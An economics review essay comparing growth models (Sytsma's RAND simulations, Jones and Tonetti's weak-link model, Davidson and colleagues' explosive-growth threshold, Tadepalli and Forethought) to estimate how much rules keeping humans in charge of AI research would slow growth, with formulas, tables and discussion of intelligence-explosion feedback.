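Sytsma takes the 0.45 from Bloom and colleagues, but it does not match any value in the summary table of their 2017 paper. Their β for the whole economy is 3.4, which would make the exponent in the printed equation −2.4. Only computer chips and one measure of cotton yields have a β as low as the RAND model's. In effect, Sytsma assumes that research across the whole economy is much closer to chip design than to farming or medicine.

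The choice of row hardly matters for assistive AI, because a tool that raises research effort by half improves technology by between 6% and 11% over twenty years, whichever row is right. It matters much more for autonomous AI researchers, since a hundredfold increase in effort leaves technology 94 times as advanced in one row and three times as advanced in another. If r is above one, automated research alone could also eventually produce explosive growth, even with people still doing all the other work.

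The study's own tests support the same conclusion. Sytsma lets the exponent shift slightly as agents take over research, and finds that a change of 0.01 moves the growth gap by between one and three percentage points. The difference between 0.45 and Bloom and colleagues' 3.4 is nearly 300 times as large as that change. If Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues are right that something other than scarce ideas has held growth back, the true β is below 3.4. Even so, anyone who proposes a value seven times smaller should have to justify it.

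A higher β would reduce the part of the gap that a rule on research could cause, but some gap would remain because AI workers would still multiply in ordinary production.

### Tools that never improve

Each simulation gives Tool World a single boost, a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.9 that stays fixed until 2045, while computing becomes 26 times cheaper and the number of agents grows. The study therefore compares AI that keeps improving with AI tools that stay as they were in 2025.

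If the multiplier started at 1.5 and rose 10% a year, it would reach 10 by 2045. Technology would then be about a third more advanced than without AI if we use Bloom and colleagues' β, and nearly twice as advanced if we use the equation as printed. If the multiplier stayed at 1.5, the gains would be 6% and 11%, respectively.

The reported gain from tools is also smaller than the equations suggest. As printed, the equations imply that a multiplier of 1.5 would put GDP about 7% or 8% ahead of an economy without AI by 2045, but Sytsma reports 3%. This may be partly because the starting growth rate of 0.9% already includes whatever help researchers were getting from AI in 2025.

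A more serious omission is human-directed research with agents. The battery chemist who directs ten cycles a week instead of one has a multiplier of 10, far above anything in Tool World. If all researchers could work like her from the start, technology in 2045 would be between 1.6 and 3.9 times as advanced as without AI, according to the table above. A country that required human approval but allowed agents could therefore do much better than Tool World and have a smaller acceleration penalty. Sytsma acknowledges that reality will probably lie between the extremes, but the model can't place it there because it leaves out the hours people spend on each project.

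### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also calculates how valuable Tool World's other advantages, above all greater safety, would have to be to make up for its slower growth. The calculation adds up output from 2025 to 2045, discounted at 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for about 21 cents. On this basis, twenty years of Tool World's output are worth about 12 times current annual GDP.

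A planner who hardly minds risk would need Tool World to be 23% better in every year, which comes to 2.8 times annual GDP. A very cautious planner would need it to be 10% better, or 1.2 times GDP, which Sytsma puts at about $32 trillion for the United States.

These amounts look small beside an economy 3.55 times as large, mainly because most of the difference comes late and discounting reduces its present value. If the gap in growth continued after 2045, the required benefit would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

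The cautious planner demands less compensation for giving up agents because he gives little weight to the few simulations with spectacular growth. The only risk in the calculation is which of the 1,000 simulations will come true, and none of them contains a disaster. Sytsma assumes that developers have made the agents safe and controllable, and that workers who lose their jobs find something else useful to do. The break-even figure therefore leaves out the danger from agents, and should be compared with a separate estimate of it. Charles Jones has made such a comparison, and finds that even explosive growth may not justify a large risk of extinction.

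Assuming that agents are safe also inflates the growth estimate for Agent World. If a serious accident led governments to shut down agents for a year, or if companies had to keep people to check the agents' work, output would be lower even without a catastrophe.

Sytsma's other headline estimate is that bringing the takeoff forward by a year would be worth about 60% of annual GDP, or 5% for each month. This is the median at a discount rate of 8%. The middle 90% of the simulations range from 20% to 380% of GDP, so the estimate is very uncertain.

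It is also probably too high. Sytsma calculates it by moving the whole path of GDP forward by a year from just before takeoff, so it includes growth that would have happened without the takeoff. The same method gives a value of about 20% of GDP for an economy growing 1.8% a year with no AI. Subtracting that leaves roughly 40% for the takeoff itself. Sytsma then divides the cautious planner's 1.2 times GDP by 5% a month and concludes that safety measures that delay the takeoff by more than about 24 months would cost more than the break-even benefit. At 40% a year, the limit would be about three years.

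Both figures are for a single economy with no rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing blocs, again with AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. In some simulations the follower catches up by copying the leader's technology. In others the leader's wider use of AI brings it more experience and more money for hardware, and its lead grows until the follower can no longer close it. Followers that respond while the gap is small do much better than those that wait. A country that had restricted agents unilaterally would therefore have to decide early whether to keep the rule, probably before it could tell whether the leader's advantage would shrink or become permanent.

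## When human tasks limit growth anyway: the weak-link model

In the RAND simulations, an AI agent can take over any job, so no part of the economy has to wait for a person. Many economists assume that some work will stay with people for decades and hold back everything that depends on it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, largely attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to this assumption. The assumption also lowers the acceleration penalty, because a rule keeping humans in charge can't take away progress that the remaining human work would have prevented anyway.

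### Tasks that depend on one another

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model GDP as the combined output of many tasks. Only people can do a task until someone automates it. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so the scarcest task limits GDP. If a restaurant had a robot that cooked a thousand meals an hour, the waiters would be the *weak link*.

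Automated goods become cheap, but people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so those goods shrink as a share of spending. Farming and manufacturing have both shrunk in this way. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it. In one illustration, Aghion and colleagues suppose that firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks left to people falls towards zero, yet people still earn about two thirds of all income, and growth stays steady.

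US growth has followed a similar pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and a 100-million-fold increase in desktop computing power.

Aghion and colleagues conclude that the same forces can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. They also find that AI could slow or even end growth if some steps of innovation need human researchers and AI makes it easier for rivals to take an innovator's customers. Firms would then have less reason to pay for the human steps.

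### Seventy years of automation

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a richer version of this model to US data. People and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, but their productivity differs, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be no higher, because those estimates include firms' freedom to automate more. Spending on computers also supports a low value. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

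To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

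Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 while existing machines kept improving. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) would have disappeared, so better machines bring little benefit if firms can't use them for more of the work.

The ChatGPT estimates are the least reliable part of this analysis, and Jones and Tonetti call them the weak link in their results in their January 2026 draft. If the true rate of automation is half as high as estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation no longer accounts for most past growth in the model.

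### The simulated future, and a ceiling on the loss

Jones and Tonetti model future automation as speeding itself up. New ideas improve machines, firms use the better machines for more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automation in production carries over to research. They use a value of one third for returns to research, in line with Bloom and colleagues and far below the value in the RAND study.

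In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical rate. In the other, they all improve as fast as machines in the computer industry, whose improvement outpaced people's by 9.5 percentage points a year. The newest results come from *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides that Charles Jones (2026) presented in May.

| Simulation | Growth in 2040 | Income per person in 2040, trend = 1 | Later income per person, trend = 1 | Largest possible loss in 2040 |
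|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pace | 2.3% | 1.04 | 1.15 in 2060 | 4% |
| Computer-industry pace | 13% | 3.2 | 23.5 in 2050 | 69% |

The trend is steady growth of 2% a year. The gains at the historical pace were 4% and 19% in the January draft and 3% and 13% in the March draft, and are now 4% and 15%. All of these are much smaller than the gap in the RAND study, where the typical Agent World economy is about 65% larger than the Tool World economy by 2045.

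The last column follows from the gains, assuming a rule on research wiped out the whole acceleration and returned the economy to its trend. At the historical pace, people would be 4% poorer in 2040 than without the rule, and 13% poorer in 2060. A real rule should cause a smaller loss, because some of the acceleration comes from automating ordinary production, which the rule would not restrict.

This ceiling holds only if the rule also allows the kind of automation that produced the trend. If a government froze the set of research tasks that machines may do, research would eventually grow only as fast as the number of researchers and their own skill. With Jones and Tonetti's parameters, ideas would then accumulate at about 0.4% a year instead of today's 1%, and growth would drop well below trend. Human-directed research is much less restrictive, since chemists could keep buying better instruments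 and automating more of their routine work. But Jones also raises the possibility that AI is the latest in a line of inventions that each kept growth from slowing. In that case, growth without AI would be below 2%, and a rule that gave up most of AI's help could push the economy below its old trend.

The ceiling also leaves out health. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than anything AI adds to GDP. But Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI and may bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link, such as the financial system. He uses a value of $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. At the historical pace, the economy could lose at most about a quarter of one year's GDP in total by 2040. A rule that removed even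 a 1% risk of death would therefore be worth several times its maximum cost over that period.

That argument fails if the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry. In that simulation, the loss is two thirds of income in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The dates are probably too early, since the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the US average. Still, the ceiling is low only if automation continues at its historical rate.

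### How much faster research could go

The same model gives a simple formula for the most that AI could speed up research while people keep some of it. Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks, and x is the amount of work done on each. Then

research output = [average of x^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ below one, the exponent on x is negative, so the tasks with the least work count the most.

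At first, researchers spread themselves evenly, with one unit of work on each task, and output is one. Then AI takes over all but a share h of the tasks and does unlimited work on them. An infinite number raised to a negative power is zero, so those tasks drop out of the average and no longer hold anything back. The researchers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/h units of work. The average becomes h^(1/σ), and research output rises to

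largest speed-up = h^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks that people keep (h) | σ near zero | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

The battery chemist who keeps four of her forty hours has an h of 10%. Every cycle needs all four hours, so σ is near zero, and the formula gives the same ten cycles a week as before. With a higher σ, AI could partly make up for her limited time, for example by simulating thousands of electrolytes so thoroughly that she had to judge only the best few.

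If returns to research are 0.32, a 27-fold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about 2.9 times as advanced. Human-directed research could therefore achieve a great deal even if people remained the bottleneck.

Most of the speed-up at σ = 0.3 comes from moving researchers to the tasks that remain. If the people who used to write code or search the literature can't do the chemist's part of the job, AI raises output only 2.7-fold instead of 27-fold. Jones and Tonetti leave out this movement when they estimate that unlimited AI for all cognitive work, which earns about a third of GDP, would raise GDP by just under a fifth. In the same model, GDP would rise by nearly a half if the displaced workers took up the remaining human jobs and were equally good at them.

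In practice, AI work is never unlimited, because it requires computing power. The table therefore gives upper limits.

### Limits set by rules and limits set by technology

The formula gives the same answer whether people keep a task because AI can't do it or because a rule forbids it. But only the second kind of limit is a cost of the rule. Let t be the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and h the share that people do once the rule is in force, counting both the tasks it reserves and the ones AI can't do. Dividing the speed-up without the rule by the speed-up with it gives

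acceleration penalty = (h/t)^(1/(1−σ))

A result of one means the rule doesn't slow research, and a result of two means research would go twice as fast without it. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 and a rule that reserves 10% of research tasks for people.

| Tasks AI cannot do (t) | Overlap with the reserved tasks | Tasks people do under the rule (h) | Research speed without the rule, compared with the rule |
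|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All the same tasks | 10% | 1 |
| 10% | Half the same | 15% | 1.8 |
| 10% | None the same | 20% | 2.7 |
| 1% | All of them reserved | 10% | 27 |
| None | – | 10% | No limit |

A rule that reserves tasks for humans doesn't slow growth if those tasks are exactly the ones AI can't do, but if AI can do everything, the rule causes the entire limit on growth. The same rule can therefore have no effect in one decade and slow growth severely in the next.

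In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Human-directed research reserves these decisions for people. As long as people are better at making them than AI, a company would keep people in that role without being told to.

However, Jones and Tonetti also rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. People find it hard to choose a promising hypothesis, but easy to pick up a cracked flask without spilling it. If the paradox applies to research, AI may learn to choose hypotheses long before robots can handle glassware. People would then do the thinking because the rule requires it and the bench work because robots can't, as in the third row of the table.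 Reserving tasks for people would therefore start to slow growth well before AI could do everything.

Approval is a separate problem because a rule requiring it may create checks that nobody would otherwise do. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, adding new ones can easily reduce output.

Their simulations show how long a permanent limit can go unnoticed. In one version, 3% of tasks always need people, while in another, machines eventually take over everything. At the historical pace, the two economies are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Then growth explodes in the fully automated economy and slows in the other to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. A rule that reserved the same 3% of tasks would have the same effect, so voters could live under it all their lives without noticing a loss. At the computer industry's pace, the two paths separate before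 2060. At either pace, the 3% are the hardest tasks to automate, but a legislator could easily reserve easier ones.

### How fast the human tasks are disappearing

The penalty therefore depends on how quickly t falls. Suppose people did 19% of research tasks in 2023, as they did in business generally, and a rule reserves the hardest 10% for people. At the historical rate of automation, the rule would make no difference until about 2061. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2% a year, it would start to slow research in about 2038. It would do so by 2030 only if automation ran at about 9% a year, more than five times its historical rate.

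Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts even faster growth, reaching at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that by about 2030 AI will exceed human productivity at every task that growth requires, with general-purpose robots doing the physical ones. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to capture much of the recent progress. Once people are no longer the weak link, the elasticity between their tasks and the rest no longer matters. Tom Davidson and co-authors argue that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks even before every task is automated.

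Evidence from software supports the objection. Jones himself reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam, and he thinks agents may automate most coding within a decade. Jones and Tonetti also find that automation in the software industry has sped up substantially over time. A two-hour exam covers only part of a programmer's job, but a historical average of 1.7% a year is clearly a poor guide to this kind of work. The evidence is much weaker for physical tasks, where Bayesian Investor infers rapid progress largely from the trend in cognitive benchmarks and from early demonstrations of dexterous robots.

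Jones replies with cases in which the last few tasks took much longer to automate than the first ones. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Conversable Economist adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and governments may be slow to adapt to it.

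These examples are more about spreading a technology than discovering one, and a mathematician doesn't have to wait for roads or hospitals. They apply much better to research that depends on the physical world, such as the battery tests, where removing the chemist saved little time because charging took so long. The objection is strongest for mathematics and software, while the reply is strongest for medicine and materials.

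That division limits how much the wider economy can lose. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that even infinitely productive software would make the economy at most about 2% richer. The main exception is software that improves AI itself, because better AI could automate other tasks throughout the economy.

Some of the delay from slow institutions comes from rules. A drug trial takes years partly because the disease develops slowly, and partly because regulators require more patients and longer follow-up. If a government relaxed those requirements to get new medicines sooner, people's share of the work would hold back more of the research, and keeping humans in charge would reduce growth by more.

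## How much automation is enough: the threshold model of Davidson and co-authors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a model in which growth becomes explosive once AI takes over 13% of the tasks people now do (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, US National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155). Jones and Tonetti's economy, by contrast, can automate most of its tasks and still grow steadily for decades. In the Davidson model, a rule that holds automation just below 13% therefore has a completely different long-run cost from one that holds it just above.

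### How one doubling of AI leads to the next

In the model, the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficient AI software is, how much computing a dollar buys and how much the economy spends on computing. Software and hardware research enlarge this workforce directly. General research, which covers everything from medicine to logistics, does so indirectly, because better technology raises output and the economy spends part of the extra output on computing. AI that works in ordinary jobs also raises output, and so enlarges the workforce in the same way. The larger workforce then does more research of every kind.

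With the weights that Davidson and colleagues calibrate from past data, growth is explosive if

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Here fS, fH and fA are the automated shares of software, hardware and general research, and fY is the automated share of ordinary production.

The weights are easiest to understand as doublings. If AI does 10% of hardware research tasks and the AI workforce doubles, hardware research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or 7%, because the baseline model uses an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. Returns to research in hardware are 5, the value that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for computer chips, so the extra effort eventually raises the computing a dollar buys by 41%. This is half a doubling, and it enlarges the AI workforce by the same proportion.

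| Term | Sector | Where the weight comes from | Extra doublings if AI does 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| fS | Software research | r of 1 | 0.10 |
| 5fH | Hardware research | r of 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.53fA | General research | r of 0.32, divided by labour's 60% share of income | 0.05 |
| fY | Ordinary production | Output rises in proportion to labour once firms have built enough machines | 0.10 |

The division by 0.6 reflects investment. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output pays for machinery, and the machinery raises output again.

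With 10% automation everywhere, the terms add up to 0.75. One doubling of the AI workforce leads to another 0.75 of a doubling, which leads to 0.57, and so on, for a total of about four doublings. If the sum is above one, each round is larger than the one before and growth does not level off.

Setting the sum to one gives the thresholds. Growth becomes explosive with 13% automation in all four sectors, with 17% in software and hardware research, or with 20% in hardware research alone. Software research alone would need about 100%. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in production. The weights in the condition give a ratio of five, and ten is close to the ratio between hardware research and general research.

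The returns to general research made a large difference in the RAND study but barely affect these thresholds. Tripling the returns from 0.32 would lower the economy-wide threshold only from 13% to 12%.

### A 10% cap and a 15% cap

Below the threshold, growth eventually settles at a constant rate. If AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere and investment keeps pace with output, then in a simplified version of the equations that rate is (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f) times what it would be without AI. The denominator reflects the feedback, and the numerator reflects the smaller share of tasks done by people, whose numbers also contribute to growth.

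| Share of tasks AI does | Sum of the terms | Long-run growth, no AI = 1 | Output growth if the workforce grows 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 1.5 | 1.4% |
| 8% | 0.60 | 2.3 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| 12% | 0.90 | 9.1 | 8.4% |
| 15% | 1.13 | No limit | No limit |

The column puts the point at which growth doubles at 8% of tasks, slightly higher than the 7% that this formula gives.

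The acceleration penalty depends on how much AI could automate without the rule. Suppose a government caps automation at 5%. If AI could automate only 8%, the cap lowers annual growth by 0.7 percentage points, a noticeable but ordinary loss. If AI could automate 12%, the cap lowers it by seven points. At 15%, the long-run loss has no limit, because growth without the cap would keep rising. A small improvement in AI can therefore turn a modest loss from an existing cap into an extremely large one.

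Between a 10% cap and a 15% cap, the long-run difference is as large as it could be. Voters might still not notice it for a long time. As an illustration, merge the four sectors into a single technology that starts out growing 5% a year, keep the human workforce constant, and let growth change with the level of technology, A:

growth rate = 5% × A^(F − 1)

where F is the sum of the terms.

| Years | Technology under a 10% cap | Technology under a 15% cap | Ratio |
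|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 21 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 26 | 3,100 | 120 |
| 154 | 75 | Infinite | – |

After twenty years, the level of technology is 16% lower under the stricter cap, a much smaller gap than the one between the RAND study's two economies. It takes several decades to become clear that only one path is explosive. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn in their column that an economy close to the threshold may take many decades to reach infinity.

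### Why one simulation takes only six years

In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. The terms add up to 1.33, which is further above the threshold than the total under the 15% cap, but the date is early mainly because AI technology already improves very quickly.

According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. If the single technology in the illustration started out growing 100% a year instead of 5%, it would reach infinity in about three years with a sum of 1.33. The paper's simulation takes longer, presumably because hardware and the rest of the economy improve more slowly than software.

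Since no real economy will produce infinite output, the date marks when something outside the model, such as a shortage of electricity or chip factories, must limit growth. The six years start when AI does all software research, which hasn't happened yet. The simulation also leaves out any bottleneck from human tasks.

### Keeping one kind of research human

Hardware research has five times the weight of software research, but whether a rule confined to hardware is the best way to prevent explosive growth depends on which tasks AI has taken over. The table gives the sum of the terms for three patterns of automation, both without a rule and with one that bars AI from either hardware or software research.

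| What AI would do without a rule | No rule | Only hardware research stays human | Only software research stays human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of tasks everywhere | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 1.08 | 0.33 |

If AI spreads evenly, keeping hardware research human brings the sum far below the threshold of one, while keeping software research human leaves it just below. If AI is mostly in software, keeping software research human has by far the larger effect. When software research is fully automated, keeping hardware research human delays explosive growth but does not prevent it.

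AI development so far looks much more like the lower two rows. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Davidson and Korinek. So the rule on software research would do the most to prevent explosive growth, and for the same reason it would cause the largest acceleration penalty.

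The two fields also differ in speed. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use better software in the next round of research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A ban on AI in hardware research might therefore barely affect growth in the first few years but still change the eventual outcome. The threshold condition doesn't account for whether an effect arrives next year or in 2045.

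### How firm are the weights?

The r of 5 for hardware is the most important number in the condition, accounting for two thirds of the total weight. Advances borrowed from other fields have probably inflated it. With an r of 2.5, the economy-wide threshold would rise from 13% to 20%, and the threshold for hardware research alone from 20% to 40%. A 15% cap would then be below the economy-wide threshold instead of above it.

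The value of r for software has less effect on the economy-wide threshold, but it determines whether automating software research alone could produce explosive growth. Automating half of that research would be enough if r is 2, but even complete automation would not be if r is 0.5. Published central estimates range from 0.8 to 4, so the evidence does not establish whether the true value is above or below the baseline of 1.

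Software research also needs chips for its experiments, and AI researchers may have to wait for them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. In their baseline specification the two are strong substitutes. When they allowed for experiments that must grow along with the largest models, the elasticity of substitution fell to about zero, so more researchers add almost nothing without more computing. If the second specification is right, automating all software research would contribute far less than the 1.0 it adds in the six-year simulation, where the other terms total only 0.33.

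### When human tasks hold back the rest

The low thresholds depend above all on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. At that value, enough AI labor can always make up for scarce human work, although it takes a great deal if people still do most of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues say in their column that they consider bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, and that the 13% figure excludes them.

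History also suggests a lower elasticity. If the elasticity were one and all tasks were equally important, people's share of income would equal their share of tasks. But by Jones and Tonetti's count, people did only 19% of business tasks in 2023, while workers earned about 60% of income. The count relies on ChatGPT's judgement, but it would have to be too low by a factor of three to explain the gap.

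If the elasticity is below one, the feedback weakens as AI becomes plentiful, which Davidson and colleagues call *endogenous dampening*. The condition then uses AI's weight in the sector, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when the AI workforce grows by 1%. At an elasticity of one, that weight equals the share of tasks AI does. The next table uses an elasticity of 0.5 and a starting weight of 15%.

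| Size of the AI workforce, start = 1 | AI's weight if it still does 15% of tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep its weight at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 85% |

If automation stays at 15%, a tenfold increase in the AI workforce reduces the sum of the terms from 1.13 to 0.13, and any explosion ends soon after it starts. The choice between a 10% cap and a 15% cap then matters very little. By the formula for the largest possible speed-up, unlimited AI could raise research output by at most 23% under the 10% cap and 38% under the 15% cap.

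But Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The right-hand column shows roughly how fast that is. For every tenfold increase in the AI workforce, AI has to take over about two thirds of the remaining human tasks in the long run. If computing and software efficiency both kept improving at the rates in the column, the AI workforce would grow almost tenfold a year, and AI's share of tasks would have to rise from 15% to 85% in about three years.

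Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates how fast automation must proceed in research inside AI companies if the number of chips and human researchers is held constant. Human tasks set a ceiling on research output, and the ceiling rises as their share of tasks shrinks. Leading AI companies have been increasing their research staff about 2.4-fold a year, so for AI to replace that growth and still speed up progress, the ceiling has to rise more than 2.4-fold a year. This requires the human share to fall by at least 28% a year at an elasticity of 0.61, or at least 45% a year at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Across the economy since 1950, it fell by about 1.7% a year.

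Tadepalli estimates that in AI research the human share of the work falls much faster than required, by about 69% a year from software progress alone. The estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If long tasks are as common in AI research as in METR's test suite, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the increase in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power.

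In simulations covering the uncertainty in these numbers, the human share shrinks fast enough in 85% of draws, but growth becomes explosive in only 49%. When it does not, the more common reason is that AI does not get cheaper to run quickly enough. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is a share of draws, not the probability of explosive growth.

This is the best available evidence that automation could outrun the bottlenecks, but it measures a task's difficulty by its length. People can still be needed for a short task because AI can't judge the result or because a law reserves the task for them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

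A law that permanently reserved some research tasks for people would rule out an endless explosion at any elasticity below one, but the limit on research output might be very high. If people kept 1% of research tasks, unlimited AI could still raise output more than 100,000-fold at an elasticity of 0.61.

### Is human direction a share of tasks?

In all these tests, keeping research human means reserving a percentage of the tasks for people. Requiring people to direct the research is a different kind of restriction, because choosing questions and approving steps may take them very little time.

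Suppose choosing and approving make up 3% of software research. In the six-year simulation, reserving them for people lowers fS from 100% to 97% and the sum from 1.33 to 1.30, so growth is still explosive. In the single-technology illustration with 100% starting growth, the model reaches infinity about four months later. To bring the sum below one, people would have to keep about a third of all software research tasks. In the baseline model, human direction therefore slows growth very little and does almost nothing to prevent it from becoming explosive.

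However, that result comes from assuming that AI can make up for missing human approvals. The battery chemist, who keeps 10% of the work, can complete only ten times as many cycles as before, because she has to approve each one. With an elasticity of one, the model would predict 63 times as many from a hundredfold increase in AI. A model of an approval rule needs an elasticity close to zero for the approval step, even if AI and people can replace each other easily everywhere else.

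Hours are also a poor measure of how much a choice matters. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. With this weighting, an afternoon choosing the next project counts no more than an afternoon fixing a broken script, even though choosing a bad project can waste months of AI work.

Suppose AI would choose projects that teach researchers twice as much as the ones people would choose. A rule leaving the choice to people would then halve the useful output of all the research that follows. In the single-technology illustration, this would move the date of infinity from about three years away to about six, whereas the hours alone would suggest a delay of four months. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. If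 people are still the better judges, handing the choice to AI would slow research down.

Neither model captures well the effect of AI choosing research directions better than humans do. Davidson and colleagues' condition includes only shares of tasks. Tadepalli treats better choices as if AI merely did that task more cheaply, and concedes that this leaves out an explosion driven by superior research judgement.

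A regulator trying to enforce a 10% or 15% cap also couldn't rely on current staff hours, because employees stop spending time on a task once AI takes it over, and the task nearly disappears from the count. A laboratory could have automated nine tenths of its former work and still report that people do most of what remains. The regulator would have to fix the weights in advance, using a list of tasks from before the automation, and then decide how to treat new kinds of research not on the list.

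## A company's view: feedback inside AI research

For an AI developer that keeps people in charge of its research, the acceleration penalty is the lead, in months, that a rival gains by letting AI do the research alone. On current evidence, after two years of full automation that lead could be anything from nothing to more than ten years. The main uncertainty is how much faster research goes when a company adds AI researchers without adding chips.

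### How the loop works

Suppose AI can do all of a company's research on software, meaning its algorithms, data and code. When the company makes its models twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies to search for the next doubling in efficiency. Progress speeds up if finding it takes less than twice as much work as the last doubling did.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and so two months. Doubled efficiency now allows two researchers, so if the second doubling takes three papers, they finish it in 1.5 months. At that rate, each later doubling is faster still, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they last 3 months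 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. The dividing line is an r of one, where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

The company might start with a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Models have used about 500,000 tokens per task on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. But this estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need no more computation than today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

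### Estimates of r for AI software

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares the growth of software efficiency with the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above one, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Forethought also cites estimates for neighbouring fields, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

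Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. So Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If computing makes up two thirds of research spending, these figures give an r of 0.96.

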